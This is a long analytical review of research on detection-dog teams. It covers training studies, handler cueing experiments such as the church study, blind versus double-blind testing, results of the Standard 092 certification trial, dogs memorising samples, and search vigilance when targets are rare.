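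The false alerts are a drawback. The teams reported 12 boxes before the training and 30 after it, and the share of reports that were correct fell slightly, from 58 to 53 per cent. Bunker and colleagues suggest that the dogs had become more willing to respond to weak evidence and expected to find something. Every row in the training contained a target, so the dogs never practised searching a row without one.

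It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the training. No control group took the test twice without it, and practice alone can have a large effect. In the earlier trial, *Explosive detection canines in the field*, finds in taped boxes rose without this course from 5 per cent on the first day to 67 per cent on the second. The extra work on TNT makes the TNT result even harder to interpret. Bunker and colleagues also tested the dogs straight after training, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

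### What handlers report about their training

Sucher and colleagues' survey drew 102 responses, 62 of them complete, from handlers in 29 American states. Lack of time does not seem to be the main problem, since 90 per cent said they trained for more than four hours a week, or roughly the 16 hours a month that the standards ask for. Their sources of guidance varied much more, with about 31 per cent using training guides from a national agency or certifying body, another 31 per cent using their own department's, and 26 per cent having no guide.

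Certification was compulsory for 92 per cent of the handlers, but 44 per cent had never heard of Standard 092, the American standard for explosives dogs. Only 14 per cent said their dog was certified under it, and 69 per cent did not know the OSAC subcommittee that drafts such standards.

The researchers recruited these volunteer handlers through social media and dog-handling associations. Handlers who belong to associations and answer surveys about standards probably know more about those standards than most, so awareness among all handlers may be even lower. Handlers who don't know the standards may still be well trained, because a department may follow similar rules without mentioning where they came from.

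The interviews took place at two of the three sites of the 56-team trial. Private contractors in particular said they struggled to get real explosives and realistic places to train. Others blamed staff shortages, and one said they could count on two hands the times they had been able to run their dog. Several had ideas about how odour moves or goes "stale" that did not match the research. Handlers in the parcel study also mentioned limited access to TNT. This may be why so few of their dogs recognised it, but Bunker and colleagues did not measure each dog's previous exposure to TNT.

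### The dispute over double-blind training

Trainers disagree about whether anyone present during training should know where the target is. Weiman (2026), in *The Double Blind Training Trap*, argues that someone must. Weiman is a retired sheriff's-office trainer who works with PACKTRACK, a record-keeping system for police dogs. In double-blind training as he defines it, neither the handler nor the trainer knows whether there is a target, where it is or what the exercise is for. If the dog sits, they do not know whether to reward it. If it walks past a target, they do not know that it has made a mistake, let alone whether the dog, the handler or the air current was responsible. Weiman calls this "shared ignorance", though he does not object to double-blind testing.

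His concern about rewards is justified. In the double-blind sessions of *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection*, the dogs received a reward whether or not they had chosen correctly, so any dog that chose wrongly was learning to repeat the error.

Supporters of double-blind training reply that teams should practise in the conditions they work in. Sucher and colleagues think teams expected to work double-blind will probably benefit from training that way. NPSA warns that a dog trained around people who know where the target is may come to rely on their cues and then fail a double-blind test. It recommends double-blind training whenever possible, but accepts that this will not be practical for every search.

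NPSA also explains how to reward the dog when the handler doesn't know the right answer. A hidden observer who knows it can confirm each alert, as in *Dogs can discriminate between human baseline and psychological stress condition odours*, or the handler can open the cupboard after the dog alerts and check for the sample before rewarding the dog. Either way, the people beside the dog don't learn the answer until the handler has committed to one.

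Much of the dispute is therefore about what "double-blind" means. Weiman criticizes an exercise in which nobody has the answer in time to use it, whereas NPSA recommends one in which someone out of sight has it. FIU News describes double-blind training as training in which neither the dog nor the handler knows the location, which would usually count as single-blind.

Correcting a miss is harder than rewarding a correct alert. If the dog passes a target without alerting, the handler has no reason to call the observer or open the cupboard. An observer watching by video can explain the mistake afterwards, but by then it may be too late to correct the dog. For teaching a new odour or fixing a particular fault, it is probably better to have a trainer nearby who knows where the target is. Difficult practice with poor feedback could also do harm. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under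 double-blind field conditions*, a study of dogs that follow a person's scent, suggests that repeated practice with weak or ambiguous scent may make a dog rely more on other cues, such as its handler. This is speculative, since the study found no systematic effect of training experience.

Blind practice seems most useful for the handler, who might otherwise see a change in the dog's behaviour only because they expect one. Handlers have to judge the dog's behaviour before they learn the answer to find out whether they can read it. Blind practice can begin once the dog knows the odour well, while informed training continues for new skills.

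A trainer can stop a search, make it easier or reveal the answer, because training is supposed to change the team. An assessor who does the same spoils the test, which is supposed to measure the team as it is. For the same reason, a high hit rate in a training log means little if the handler knew where the samples were. NPSA's model record therefore has a column for whether the handler was blind to each sample.

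### Guide dogs and the right to refuse

A guide dog's handler is also the person whose safety depends on the dog. Professional trainers usually train the dog first, and the school then matches it with a blind or partially sighted person. The school considers factors such as walking speed, strength, home life and regular routes, since a strong, fast dog may drag a slow walker, and a dog that is calm in a village may not cope with a busy station. The new pair then trains together under an instructor.

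*Balancing Objectivity and Welfare*, which studies guide-dog certification, puts certification before a dog is matched with an owner. Tests with both familiar and unfamiliar handlers are meant to show that the dog can do the work whoever gives the cues. The drug-dog draft does almost the reverse, certifying one dog with one named handler. Even after certification, more than a third of guide dogs go back to the training organisation before retirement, although owners are generally very satisfied with how well they and their dogs suit each other. Some may be poor matches, while others may go back because of illness or a change in the owner's life.

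A guide dog's handler chooses the route, listens to the traffic and tells the dog to go forward. If a car is coming, the dog should refuse, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. They teach the dog to obey first, and then to refuse when obeying would be dangerous, for example by having a colleague drive a car across its path.

A guide dog's handler has to learn when to accept the dog's refusal to go forward. The dog may have stopped for a quiet electric car, a hole or a low branch, but it may also be frightened or distracted by another dog. The handler can listen again, feel ahead with a foot, wait a moment and repeat the command. During their training together, the instructor can say what was in the way, much as a detection trainer can tell a handler which locker held the sample. Later the handler often has to decide without that help. Accepting a needless refusal usually delays the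 handler by a few seconds, while overruling a correct one could be fatal, so it makes sense to believe the dog at first and then check. But a handler who never questions a refusal may wait a long time at the kerb when the dog is only distracted.

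## How much of the team's result comes from the handler?

A handler often has an opinion about where the target is before the dog has smelled anything, perhaps because of a tip-off, a nervous driver or a badly closed suitcase. In the best-known experiment on how such opinions affect a search, eighteen teams searched church rooms that contained no targets.

### Eighteen teams and nothing to find

For *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) recruited teams certified to find drugs, explosives or both. According to UC Davis Health (2011), part of the researchers' university, the dogs had two to seven years' experience and some handlers had up to eighteen. The researchers chose a church as the site because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives, and no team had been there before.

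The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three of their dogs' target scents, and that red paper marked a scent's location in two of the rooms. But no room contained a target scent. The first room had no paper and no decoys. The second had only red paper. The third had hidden decoys, sausages and tennis balls, to draw the dog to a false location. The fourth had red paper at the same place as the hidden sausages and balls.

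Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time, and the order of the rooms varied between teams. An observer who did not know how the researchers had set up each room recorded every alert the handler called and its location. None of the 144 searches should have produced an alert, but the handlers called 225. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011), an article critical of police dogs, reports that handlers called at least one alert in 123 searches and none in the other 21.

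One team seems to have called no alerts, according to *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011), a commentary on what the experiment means for evidence in court. If so, that team accounted for eight of the 21 clean searches, and the other 17 teams completed only 13 of their 136 searches without a false alert, just under 10 per cent.

The average number of alerts did not differ between the four kinds of room. The red paper mainly changed where the alerts were. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than anywhere else, and the paper attracted more alerts than the sausages and tennis balls did. Searches with no alerts were also more common in the rooms without paper. Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong; FirstNerve's *A Dog's Life* (2011), for example, places the great majority of the false alerts in the rooms with red paper.

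The clustering is good evidence that a suggestion to the handler can change where a team alerts. But we can't tell from the experiment how many of the 225 alerts the teams would have given anyway, because the handlers had been led to expect targets in every room, including the one with neither paper nor decoy, and nobody searched the same rooms believing them to be empty. Lit and colleagues nevertheless treat the high total as confirmation that handlers' beliefs affect performance.

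### Cueing the dog or misreading it

A handler who sees red paper on a cupboard door might slow down and look at the cupboard. The leash would tighten, and the dog might sit because in training people have often behaved like this just before a reward. In that case the handler would have cued the dog. Or the dog might sniff the door for a second and move on, and the handler, expecting an alert, might mistake the sniff for one. He might even call an alert when the dog has done nothing unusual. The observer in the church would have recorded an alert at the cupboard in all three cases.

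Lit and colleagues did not film the searches, so nobody can check whether the dogs gave the alerts that handlers called. FirstNerve reports that the researchers considered the possibility that handlers were calling alerts the dogs had not given, but dismissed it in favour of subtle cues. In their abstract, they write more cautiously that belief "potentiated handler identification of detection dog alerts", which is compatible with either explanation. The word "alert" is also ambiguous. According to NIST, agencies have used it for anything from a change of behaviour to the final trained response.

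Other evidence suggests that both things happen. Papet, who has trained and tested teams for homeland security work, found that handlers could cue dogs by changing their tone of voice, reaching for the reward too soon, circling back to a place the dog had already sniffed, or standing still near a possible target. Ensminger and Papet also describe a 2010 experiment in which dogs followed human scent taken from car bomb fragments. Two dogs picked out the wrong person, and the researchers concluded from the video that the handlers had cued them.

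Two Nebraska court cases show how video can help to tell cueing from misreading. In the first, from 2000, a trooper testified that his dog had alerted by sniffing more intensely around parts of a car. The dog was trained to alert by scratching, but it had not scratched. The defence experts saw nothing on the tape suggesting that the dog had found drugs, and the court threw out the evidence because it wanted a response that other people could see. In the second, from 2008, the dog did sit, but only after it had tried to go back to the police car and the deputy had pulled it back to the rear bumper. A defence expert pointed out that the deputy raised his hand immediately before the dog sat. The court did not accept that alert as reliable either.

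A programme needs to know whether the dog is responding to the handler's cues or the handler is misreading the dog, because the remedies differ. A dog that sits when the leash tightens needs practice with handlers who tighten the leash where there is no target. A handler who mistakes an ordinary sniff for an alert needs practice judging the dog's behaviour before being told whether a target is present.

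Filming the searches and showing the videos to people who did not know where the paper was would have helped considerably to distinguish the two explanations. If those viewers also saw the dogs sit at the marked spots, the dogs had probably responded to cues. Lit asked for a replication with video, but could not recruit dog teams for further research. She told American public radio that the study had been "a real career-ender", and WSIU reports that trainers and handlers denounced it, partly because they felt the researchers had tricked participants.

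### Objections to the church experiment

Some of the complaints were about odour. To make the deception believable, an experimenter began each testing day by carrying marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms and briefly setting them down by the door. Every sample was in three sealed bags, but Ensminger and Papet point out that the experimenter used about 170 grams of gunpowder, while many trainers use between one and ten, and that the canvas bag holding it may have spread the smell. Lit and colleagues had anticipated the objection, writing that no dog alerted around the door where the containers had stood and that detection dogs learn to find an odour's source rather than scattered traces of it.

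Ensminger and Papet reply that following scattered traces is how a dog gets to a source. They are right that the researchers should have included rooms where nobody had carried the samples. Stray odour might explain some of the 225 alerts, but not why so many were at a piece of red paper.

Some handlers suggested that the dogs were alerting where earlier dogs had left saliva. Lit and colleagues replied that this could not explain the difference between marked and unmarked rooms. Their reply is incomplete, because if the first few teams alerted at the paper markers, their dogs may have left traces there for later dogs to find. The markers would still have started the pattern, but the eighteen teams' results would not be independent. However, the alerts were spread over many other locations, which counts against the dogs mostly copying one another.

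The more interesting objection came from a reader of SkeptVet's *Handlers Can Unintentionally Influence Detection Dog Performance* who described himself as an explosives-dog handler. He complained that the researchers had told the handlers as fact that the piece of paper marked a target. Trainers often mark a hiding place when teaching a dog a new odour, and the handler then encourages the dog to alert there. He would have told the handlers only that the paper *might* mark a target, to test whether they trusted their dogs. The blog's author replied that, as far as he understood, the researchers had presented the exercise as a test, not as training.

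If handlers believe the experimenter, they have good reason to expect a target at the paper, and they can reasonably give more weight to a faint sign there than elsewhere. But others then learn very little from the alert, because it mostly reflects what the handler already believed. As Ensminger and Papet put it, an alert that comes from the officer's hunch is not independent support for the hunch.

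They compare the experiment to a case in which police have watched someone drive off with a pound of marijuana and get out of the car without it. In an ordinary traffic stop the officer has only a suspicion, so the effect may be weaker, though perhaps not by much. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington State, told the radio reporter that the dogs "are mainly used to confirm what we already suspect".

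### Searching without a false marker

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, tested teams in conditions closer to ordinary work. They wrote that nobody had yet followed up the church experiment. They recruited 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs search for essential oils in competitions. Every team searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. The researchers told about half the handlers only that there were three areas. They told the others that there were exactly two targets and that one area was blank.

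| | First area (one target) | Second area (one target) | Third area (blank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional teams that found the target | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | – |
| Professional teams with a false alert | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Sport teams that found the target | 31 of 39 | 20 of 39 | – |
| Sport teams with a false alert | 15 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 20 of 39 |

Informed and uninformed handlers did not differ significantly in how often they called a false alert in the blank third area. This is only weak evidence against the church experiment's finding, because the information seems to have done little to change what the handlers believed. When the researchers asked the handlers afterwards how strongly they had expected a target there, the two groups gave similar answers.

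The misses may be one reason for this. An informed handler could work out that the third area was blank only after finding both targets. Half the professional teams missed the first target, and the researchers did not tell handlers about their misses until the end. A handler who found nothing in the first area and trusted the instructions would conclude that this area was the blank one, so the information would strengthen their false belief that the third area held a target.

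The professional groups were also small, with ten teams each, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Eight of these twenty teams alerted in the blank area. Even if six of the eight had been uninformed and two informed, the difference would not have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 17 per cent of the time (by an exact test).

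Some of the sport teams' behaviour did change. Uninformed teams searched the blank area for 69 seconds longer than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. DeChant and colleagues compare this looking back to the way pet dogs look to their owners when they can't open a box of food. The professional teams showed no significant difference on either measure.

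Eight informed sport handlers found both targets, so they could have worked out that the third area was blank. Two of them called an alert there anyway, which shows that having that information does not always prevent a false alert. They may have forgotten the instructions, suspected a trick, or trusted the dog more than the experimenter.

The results also suggest that many of the alerts in the church experiment might have happened without any deception. With no red paper and no promise of a target in the room, 40 per cent of the professional teams and 51 per cent of the sport teams still called a false alert in a blank area. In the church, teams did so in 85 per cent of searches. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the teams, rooms and time limits differed.

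DeChant and colleagues filmed the dogs, so they could also examine missed targets. When a team missed a target, the professional dogs had sniffed at its location for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby, and the sport dogs for about 3 seconds longer. In at least some of these misses, the dog had probably noticed something but either did not give its trained response or gave one that the handler did not recognise.

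A more attentive handler might have turned some of these misses into finds. But reporting every long sniff as an alert would be risky. The researchers compared each missed target with only one other spot, which doesn't show how often a dog searching a room lingers at spots with no target.

### When the assessor does not know either

In a second experiment, 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams did one single-blind and one double-blind search. Accuracy was about the same in both. DeChant and colleagues conclude that an impartial judge can know the answer without giving it away. But they add that their judge was a trained researcher who knew about unintentional cueing, and that a judge who wants the dog to pass might behave differently.

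The double-blind search was also only partly blind. The same researcher, who knew where the target was, stayed in the room and faced the wall. Her face and hands could no longer help the dog much, but the team might still have heard her move. Both searches had a target, and the handlers knew this because their instructions mentioned that she would know where it was. Each team did only one search in each condition, and no area was blank, so the experiment tested only whether a watching judge helps teams find a target they know is there.

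The largest comparison so far comes from certification trials. In *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed annual drug-dog tests from 2012 to 2017, with 667 first attempts by 133 teams. Teams passed 94 per cent of vehicle searches in single-blind trials and 72 per cent in double-blind trials. For luggage searches, the pass rates were 100 and 88 per cent.

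The assessors may have been cueing the teams in the single-blind trials. But in the double-blind trials, neither the handler nor the assessor knew how many targets there were or where they were, and a handler who can't count on a target being there has a harder job even if no assessor cues the team.

Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, has seen this in double-blind tests that he designs by rolling dice, so sometimes several searches in a row have no drugs to find. He told the radio reporter that some new teams failed such a sequence because they kept working the car until they "maybe" saw something that wasn't there. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary what the assessor knows while holding constant what the handler knows about the number of targets.

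Many teams that failed a double-blind trial passed on the second attempt. Quigley-McBride and colleagues take this as a sign that a little practice may solve the problem, but some of these teams would have passed the second time by luck. If every team had a 72 per cent chance of passing each vehicle search, then 72 per cent of those that failed would pass the next time without having learned anything. Twenty handlers who answered a follow-up survey mostly liked the double-blind trials, which they found harder and more like real work.

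These trials are much closer to a working team's real test than DeChant and colleagues' small experiment, and the drop in the pass rate is large enough to matter. Whichever explanation is right, a certifying body that runs only single-blind tests should expect some of its certified teams to fail a double-blind one.

### A different person on the leash

Belief is only part of what a handler contributes. Researchers can test how much depends on the particular person by keeping the dog and changing the handler. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, three of the nine dogs did not work for the second handler. On average, the dogs found significantly more targets with the first. With the second, they spent more time distracted and carried their tails lower, and the more distracted a dog was, the fewer targets it found (a correlation of −0.92).

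The share of alerts that were correct also fell, from an average of 81 per cent to 54 per cent, though this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the fall came from the three dogs that did not work, which scored zero. The other six must have averaged about 80 per cent with the second handler, nearly the same as all nine had with the first. In this small group, changing the handler mainly affected whether a dog would search at all. Anyone watching can see a dog refuse to work, so this failure is less dangerous than one in which the dog seems to search normally but misses things.

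With only two handlers, we can't tell whether the dogs did worse with the second because they didn't know that handler or because the handler was less skilled. Measuring the handler's share of the result would require several dogs to each work with several handlers they knew about equally well. Even then, the figure would apply only to that task. A handler matters more in a cluttered warehouse, where someone has to decide which shelves the dog should check, than beside a row of identical boxes.

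The same handler can also vary from day to day. In 2014, Zubedat and colleagues studied how handlers' stress affected dogs in an explosives-detection task, and DeChant and colleagues cite their work for the view that the bond between handler and dog could influence performance. If stress affects the dog, for better or worse, even a certificate that names both handler and dog describes the team only as it was on the day of the test. An assessor could learn more by testing the same team when the handler is rested and again at the end of a long shift.

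### Rats with interchangeable handlers

APOPO, a charity that trains African giant pouched rats in Tanzania, lets each rat work with whichever trained handlers are on duty instead of pairing it with one person. On a minefield, two handlers stand on opposite sides of a strip of ground and hold a line between them. The rat wears a harness clipped to the line, walks back and forth across the strip, and scratches at the surface where it smells explosives. In the charity's tuberculosis work, the rat goes along a row of holes with a sputum sample under each, and holds its nose over a hole for a few seconds if it detects the disease.

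This is possible because the handlers have so little to decide. The line guides the rat over the whole strip, so an impatient handler is less likely to hurry it past a corner. Scratching and holding the nose still are much easier to recognise than the way a particular dog closes its mouth, and a new handler can learn to spot them without knowing the individual rat. The programme can specify in advance how many seconds over a hole count as a positive.

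The rats could still pick up cues from the people handling them. A handler who knew which sample was positive might move the rat on a little more slowly there, so the people beside the rat should not know the answer. Routinely changing handlers does not prove that the handlers make no difference. To test that, the charity would have to compare the same rat's hit rate and false alert rate with different people, which it is in a good position to do because each rat works with several.

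Dogs can work in a similar way. Lazarowski and colleagues describe dogs that learned to hold their nose in a port when they smelled the target and to push a lever when they did not. A machine can record both responses, so nobody has to interpret the dog's behavior.

Many other set-ups remove only some of the handler's influence. In *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer*, a machine presented the odours and the experimenter sat facing the wall, but the handler still had to say which port the dog had chosen. In *A case study comparing the detection ability of cadaver detection dogs*, police dogs searched for buried remains without guidance from their handlers, who on the first trial did not know where the remains were. But a trainer who knew the location watched from a distance and judged whether each dog had given a definite alert.

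A programme can reasonably test the animal as an instrument, separately from its handler, if a fixed procedure brings it to every sample and a sensor, or a person who does not know the answer, can recognise its response. The programme should also check that the results stay the same with a different handler. A dog that screens a row of urine samples in a laboratory could meet all these conditions. A drug dog at the roadside meets none of them. Its handler chooses where it sniffs, interprets changes in behaviour that may be peculiar to that dog, and usually suspects the driver already, so the certificate has to cover the dog and handler together.

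Testing the dog separately is still useful when a pair fails. If the dog reliably recognises an odour in an automated test but the team misses it in a room, more practice with that odour is unlikely to help. The trainer should instead look at the search and at how the handler interprets the dog's behaviour.

An assessment of the pair should also test how the team performs when the handler has a mistaken expectation. Lit and colleagues created such expectations by deceiving people, and as a result lost the cooperation of the handlers they wanted to study. An assessor could instead tell the handler in advance to expect a tip before each search and that some tips will be false. If the alerts match the false tips, the team has a problem that a test without tips would have missed.

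## Does passing the test predict performance at work?

When the AAFS Standards Board published Standard 092 for explosives dogs in 2021, nobody had checked whether teams that do well on its test also do well on the job. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues made a first attempt in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, published in October 2025.

### Fifty-six teams at three sites

The study tested 56 working teams from police forces, government and private companies. Two-day trials took place in an office building in the American Southwest, a university in the Southeast and a prison in the West. The Standard 092 searches covered rooms, vehicles, parcels and luggage. The dogs also took odour recognition tests, in which they had to pick out six explosives from a line of 24 boxes.

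The researchers also staged six scenarios meant to resemble real work. In one, eight people stood with baggage, and a pressure cooker in one of the bags held two explosives, one of them only as a residue. In another, the team searched a pile of boxes that contained a herbal spray but no explosive. All the searches were single-blind, and after each alert the evaluators told the handler whether it was correct.

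Two teams left after the first morning, and none of the other 54 met the standard, which requires at least 90 per cent hits and at most 10 per cent false alerts. The best team found 88 per cent of the targets, with 6 per cent false alerts. Seven others found at least 70 per cent, but three of those seven also exceeded the limit on false alerts. Thirty-six teams found half the targets or fewer.

| | Southwest | Southeast | West |
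|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Standard 092 searches: hit rate | 38% | 72% | 42% |
| Standard 092 searches: false alert rate | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Scenarios: hit rate | 45% | 65% | 30% |
| Scenarios: false alert rate | 7% | 15% | 13% |

The table leaves out the odour recognition tests. With them, the hit rates on Standard 092 were 41, 62 and 44 per cent.

The Southeastern teams found the most targets but also gave the most false alerts. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that these teams may simply have been readier to call an alert. One way to check is to calculate d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a team can tell targets from other things, however readily it alerts. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alert rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A team that was only guessing would score zero.

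In the scenarios, d′ is about 1.4 in both the Southwest and the Southeast, so the Southeastern teams' extra finds there seem to reflect readiness to alert. In the Standard 092 searches, d′ is about 1.7 in the Southeast and 1.2 in the Southwest, so readiness alone can't explain why the Southeastern teams did better. They also had easier parcels. In the Southwest, the boxes were taped shut and full of packing material, and on the first day the teams found one explosive in them only 5 per cent of the time. In the Southeast, where the flaps were folded but not taped, the teams found it 70 per cent of the time. Many of the Southwestern handlers said they did not normally train or certify with closed boxes, a gap that the short course by Bunker and colleagues was meant to narrow.

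### Does a high score predict anything?

Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that the Standard 092 test may predict how a team performs at work. The eight best teams on the test averaged 79 per cent on it and 86 per cent in the scenarios. Teams that scored between 36 and 50 per cent on the test averaged 43 per cent on it and 38 per cent in the scenarios, and the fifteen lowest averaged 25 and 29 per cent. Two teams were exceptions, scoring no more than 50 per cent on the test but 80 and 100 per cent in the scenarios.

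The test score therefore seems to contain some information about the team. But no team passed, so the trial could not show whether teams above the 90 per cent line work better than teams just below it.

The scenario scores are also rough. Each team met only about five scenario targets over the two days, so a single find could move its score by 20 percentage points. The averages also combine teams from all three sites, so some of the agreement between test and scenario scores may come from differences between the sites. If one site had better-trained teams or easier hiding places, its teams would tend to score well on both, even if the test could not distinguish good teams from bad ones within a site. In the West, teams found 44 per cent of the targets on the test but only 30 per cent in the scenarios, so the test would have overestimated their performance.

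A larger problem is that the scenarios were staged too. They took place on the same days as the test, with some of the same explosives, and the evaluators knew the answers in both. A nervous handler, or a dog that had never smelled one of the explosives, would do badly on both. The agreement shows that a team's score does not depend much on whether the search looks like an exam or a street scene. It is weaker evidence of how the team performs on an ordinary working day, when the handler has no reason to think anyone has hidden anything. Dijkstra (2025) goes too far in the publisher's press release, *Sniffer dogs tested in real-world scenarios reveal need for wider access*, by saying that the correlation validates the new standard.

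### Why so many teams failed

One explanation is that Standard 092 is unusually demanding. Karpinsky and colleagues note that some other certifications have smaller search areas, leave out the odour recognition test or let the evaluator decide what counts. But the pass mark is not unusual. NAPWDA, an American police-dog association, requires 91.6 per cent and allows one miss. A strict pass mark is also unlikely to be the main problem, because two thirds of the teams found no more than half the targets and so were not close to passing.

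Another possible explanation is that teams rarely get to train with some of the explosives. Four of the six are expensive or hard to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when they certify. This would explain why results varied so much between explosives. For security reasons, the researchers number the explosives instead of naming them. Teams found Explosive 2 in 87, 74 and 64 per cent of cases at the three sites, while Explosive 6 had the lowest hit rate at every site. The researchers describe collecting the dog's breed, age and service, the handler's experience and the latest certification, but not which explosives each dog had trained on, so they could not check whether the dogs missed the ones they had seldom smelled.

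The results from the second day seem to support this explanation. In the Southwest, hits on Explosive 4 rose from 28 to 74 per cent and on Explosive 5 from 8 to 50 per cent. In the Southeast, hits on Explosive 5 rose from 25 to 74 per cent. After each alert on the first day, the handlers learned whether it was correct and could reward the dog, so the test also trained the dogs.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because some of the searches changed between days. Outside the odour recognition tests, Explosive 5 was in a parcel on the first day and in a room on the second, and the room search was probably easier. Explosive 2 moved from a room to a parcel, and in the West its hit rate fell from 92 to 35 per cent. Explosive 4 was in a parcel on both days, so its improvement is the most convincing. But only 12 of the 20 Southwestern teams did the second parcel search, and the weaker teams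 may have been among those that left.

Fatigue could also have played a part. The days ran from about 8:30 am to 5 pm, and Karpinsky and colleagues cite a treadmill experiment in which exercise cut dogs' accuracy on weak odours from about 87 per cent to below 45 per cent. They also blame heat, but that fits only some of their data, because teams did about equally badly on the test in the Southwest, where it was 32 to 36°C outdoors, and in the West, where it was 14 to 21°C. Fatigue also doesn't explain why the Southwestern teams improved on the second day. Nerves explain that better, because handlers may have relaxed once they knew how the trial worked, but nobody measured their stress.

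Poor access to explosives seems the most plausible main cause of the failures, along with a lack of practice on closed parcels. The trial cannot establish the cause because it was what forensic scientists call a black-box study, which measures how often people are right but not how they reach their answers. Its single-blind design is unlikely to explain the failures, because any cues the evaluators gave would probably have helped the teams, in which case the true hit rates would be even lower.

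### Passing for the wrong reason

The false alerts give some idea of what the dogs had learned. Dogs alerted most often to marker pens, and anti-static bags also ranked high. Trainers use marker pens to label sample containers and anti-static bags to store explosives, so many of the samples that dogs were rewarded for finding may have carried these smells. Among the empty items, the jars designed to hold training samples drew the most false alerts, though some dogs may have dislodged the jars and recognised them by sight.

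Such a dog may still pass, as long as the explosives in the test come with the same smells. The researchers had weighed their own explosives into anti-static bags when preparing the samples, so the smell of the bags might have contributed to some correct alerts.

A dog can also pass by memorising the samples. Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues (2014), in *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection*, tried to teach ten dogs to recognise urine from men with prostate cancer. Three reached the second stage of training, in which the dog had to pick out the one cancer sample from a line-up where the others came from men without the disease. The trainer did not know which sample was correct.

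The most successful dog, a nine-year-old Labrador, chose correctly in 80 per cent of its last 30 training runs before the test. It once got six out of eight right with samples it had never smelled. The researchers and trainers were convinced that it could smell prostate cancer.

They then gave the Labrador a double-blind test with fifteen rows of four samples, all from new donors. It found the cancer sample in two rows, when guessing would have found about four. After eight more months of training, it again found two, this time in sixteen new rows. A second dog, which had been right in half of its latest training runs, found four out of sixteen, as expected from guessing.

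Elliker and colleagues think the dogs most likely memorised the smell of each donor's urine. The researchers had assumed that samples from 50 men with cancer and 67 without would be too many for a dog to remember. But the Labrador could have achieved its latest training scores by remembering only twelve cancer samples.

The researchers also considered other explanations for the poor results. In the first test the handler rewarded every choice, right or wrong, so the dog might have given up a method that had worked in training. In the second test a referee on the telephone said whether each choice was correct, so the handler rewarded only correct ones, but the result was just as poor. Some of the men in the comparison group could have had undiagnosed cancer, but the researchers chose men whose blood tests made this unlikely.

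Dogs may still be able to smell prostate cancer. In a later double-blind pilot, *Feasibility of integrating canine olfaction with chemical and microbial profiling of urine*, two dogs each found five of seven cancer samples but also wrongly picked out between a quarter and a third of the cancer-free samples. Seven cancer samples are too few to establish how good the dogs were.

The Labrador's trainer already did not know the answer during the second stage of training, so blinding alone would not have exposed the problem; exposing it required unfamiliar samples. The review *Olfactory Science and Technology in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes the dogs' failure as possible overfitting, the statistical term for learning particular examples so closely that what is learned does not apply to new ones.

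A test sample can also be much smaller than what a dog must find at work. *An Evaluation of Detection Dog Generalization to a Large Quantity* followed up a case in which two dogs failed to alert to a large amount of an unknown explosive. In a similar setting, all seven dogs found a 30-gram training sample, but five of them missed 13 kilograms of the unknown explosive. When the researchers gave them 30 grams of it, five of the seven alerted on the first trial. A dog that reliably finds the small samples in a certification test may therefore miss a much larger amount at work.

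### Searching where there is usually nothing

The researchers first suspected that the two dogs missed the explosive because they no longer expected to find anything at work. This did not fit the results, since the dogs in the study found the training sample in the same setting. In other experiments, though, such expectations have had a large effect.

Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, trained seven experienced explosives dogs on two similar paths. Path A always had five hidden explosives and path B had none. Within a few sessions, the dogs searched path B less thoroughly. The researchers then hid one explosive on path B every fourth day, but the dogs were less likely to find it than they had been to find earlier explosives. On a new path with equally few explosives, the dogs searched more enthusiastically and found more. Rarity alone therefore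 could not explain their poor results on path B, and the dogs had learned that this particular path was not worth searching.

The effect was hard to reverse. After another twelve days of training on path B, with one explosive every day, the dogs still had not recovered their normal motivation there.

In the six-week experiment that NPSA describes, dogs that had never found anything at their workplace later found only 23 per cent of the targets there (Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues, 2015, *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*). *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches* (Angle and Waggoner, 2017) adds that these dogs began searching less carefully after just three searches. They still did well at the original training site, so an assessor who tested them there would have had no reason to fail them.

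*A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues, 2023) examined which part of a dog's work suffers when targets are rare. The researchers trained eighteen dogs, mostly from shelters, to sniff three ports in a wall and keep their noses in any port that smelled of gunpowder. The dogs worked in two nearly identical rooms, and at first 90 per cent of the trials in each room had a target. The researchers then reduced this to 10 per cent in one room, where the hit rate fell to 47 per cent. It stayed at 94 per cent in the other room.

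The dogs could still recognise the odour. When they sniffed the port that contained it, they alerted about 98 per cent of the time in either room. But in the room with few targets, they often did not search all the ports within the 45 seconds. When the researchers restored the original number of targets, the dogs recovered in the first session. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues suggest that Gazit's dogs did not recover because one target every four sessions was too few. This explanation overlooks the twelve days on which Gazit's dogs had a target in every session, though they still had far fewer targets then than on path A.

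Certified dogs may perform differently when targets are rare. In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues (2023) tested 23 certified explosives dogs with their usual handlers. In a short qualifying round, every trial had a target, and the dogs had to get most of them right. When the researchers then put a target in only two of twenty trials, the teams were right in 67 per cent of trials, mainly because they gave so many false alerts.

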